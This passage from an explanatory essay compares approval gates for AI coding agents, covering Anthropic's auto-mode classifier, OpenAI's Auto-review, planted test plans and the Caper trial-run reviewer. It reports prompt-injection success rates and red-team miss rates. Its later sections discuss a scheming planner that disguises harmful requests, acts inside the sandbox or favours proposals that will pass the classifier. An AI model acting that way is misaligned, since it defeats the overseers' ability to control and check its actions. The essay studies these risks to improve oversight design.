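Unlike Anthropic's classifier, OpenAI's reviewer can read tool results and the agent's messages to the user, according to the product's documentation, *Auto-review*. It can also look things up, though it rarely does. The additional information should help when permission depends on facts about the files, but it also gives misleading text more chances to influence the decision. The published results don't show which design is better, because the companies tested their designs on different cases.

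An outside evaluation commissioned by Anthropic compared the two products' resistance to hidden instructions. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against a GPT-5.6 model with Auto-review. But Anthropic also reports that only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against its models without auto mode, so nearly all of their resistance came from the models themselves. Auto-review appears to have contributed more, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded against the OpenAI model when it had full access and no reviewer.

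### Helping people review better

Sending people fewer requests is the most obvious improvement, but it isn't enough. Even at the testers' early-session catch rate of about 17%, the gate's value in the worked example is still negative, at −0.76.

Fewer approval requests save time, and the safest way to reduce them is to make routine work harmless. OpenAI advises adding narrow permissions for common safe tasks instead of teaching the reviewer to approve a constant stream of them. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that checks in less often with users who approve most of its requests. One simulated user with a 95% approval rate no longer had to approve low-risk plans, but the agent still stopped for warning signs such as security-related files. A real user's high approval rate might reflect fatigue.

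Sorting actions by whether they can be undone would focus review on the decisions where it matters most. In the worked example, suppose the company can recover from a bad plan with a loss of 2 instead of 20. Acting without review is then worth 0.7, slightly more than adding a reviewer with an 89% catch rate while the loss stays at 20. Moving old backups to the trash instead of erasing them could therefore help as much as an excellent reviewer, provided someone notices the mistake before the trash empties.

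Some products already sort actions this way. Anthropic says that no mode of Claude Code automatically approves certain deletions of critical folders, although users can switch that prompt off in the least restrictive mode. Vorwerck describes a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health who also set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages, which are hard to take back. These designs are sensible, but neither source measures how much harm they prevent.

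Asking reviewers to form their own judgement before they see the agent's plan should make them less dependent on it, but analysts in the farming study often gave up a stated preference when the agent disagreed. A more specific commitment might work better. Before opening the storage plan, the employee could list the files that must be kept, and ordinary software could compare that list with the plan. The employee's judgement would still count even if the agent's reasons were persuasive.

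Planting harmful plans among the real ones has better, though indirect, support. It would make problems more common and let reviewers learn what they had missed, and people in the earlier studies caught more problems under each of these conditions. The software can ensure that a planted plan is not executed if a reviewer approves it.

Planted plans also measure the catch rate, which the value calculation depends on. A reviewer who catches 24 of 30 has a true catch rate between about 63% and 90%, so 30 cases are enough to show that this reviewer is above the 55% threshold. The planted plans have to resemble real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to recognize the tests.

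### Showing what a command will do

Of these measures, displaying consequences more clearly has the strongest evidence, although that evidence comes from automated reviewers. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that the same command can do different things in different places. A command to clean up a project might delete temporary files in one folder and the only copy of the source code in another, depending on a script it runs.

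The Caper system saves the state of the sandbox, runs the agent's command there and records what changes. It condenses the record into a report of files changed, secrets read and network connections attempted. A separate model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly damaged a file. Each had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They gave the same reviewing model different information:

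| What the reviewer had | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus its own prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without a report of the observed effects, the reviewer could prevent harm only by also refusing most of the safe tasks. In the worked example, a reviewer that refuses 61.8% of good plans can't achieve a value above 0.34, even if it catches every harmful one. With the report, the reviewer blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of their safe counterparts, which gives a value of about 0.58.

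In one case, a command to update a database also deleted three tables. The report showed the file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update.

People might benefit from the same report, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this. A clear display helps most when the reviewer knows what to look for. When the researchers gave the report to a weaker model, it blocked fewer safe twins (4.9%, down from 53.9%), but more of the dangerous tasks ended in harm (33.3%, up from 25.5%). Some programmers in the study of silent defects also misread evidence that was on their screens.

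Caper also can't reverse anything that leaves the sandbox, so it blocks network access during the trial run. Testing the storage plan would require a copy or simulation of the cloud account. The report would then show the customer database disappearing, but it wouldn't show that this was the only copy unless the software also searched for others.

### Whether a model can keep the boundary

When a model takes over the approvals, the planner still can't approve its own actions. OpenAI calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox stays the same. Trębacz and colleagues give a good reason for using separate models. Training pushes the main agent to finish its task, so it may treat a refusal as another obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should go ahead.

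This stops the planner from executing on its own, but the planner and the reviewer together can still carry out nearly everything without a person's consent. The reviewer therefore has to supply much of the alignment that the gate no longer requires of the planner. It needs to understand what the user has permitted and refuse the rest. That job is narrower than planning, but the stress test shows that it can still be too hard.

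The two companies describe the protection against a deliberately deceptive planner differently. Anthropic notes that its classifier never reads the planner's reasons, so it can stop a harmful action even if the planner hides them. Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on Auto-review to stop a scheming model, which could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. Both are right about different cases, because a reviewer can block only actions that reach it and look wrong.

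The 89% catch rate is therefore least informative about the planners that most need a gate. The planted commands were not chosen to get past the classifier, whereas a capable planner with bad aims would favour proposals likely to pass. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, looked for failures, the classifier missed 12% of the company's attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. These results are encouraging, but a planner that shares the classifier's training might know its weaknesses better than outside testers do.

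A model that catches most clearly dangerous commands protects against ordinary mistakes better than a person who approves almost all of them. The person still sets the rules and decides the cases the software sends back. In OpenAI's illustration, the software sent back three actions in 10,000.
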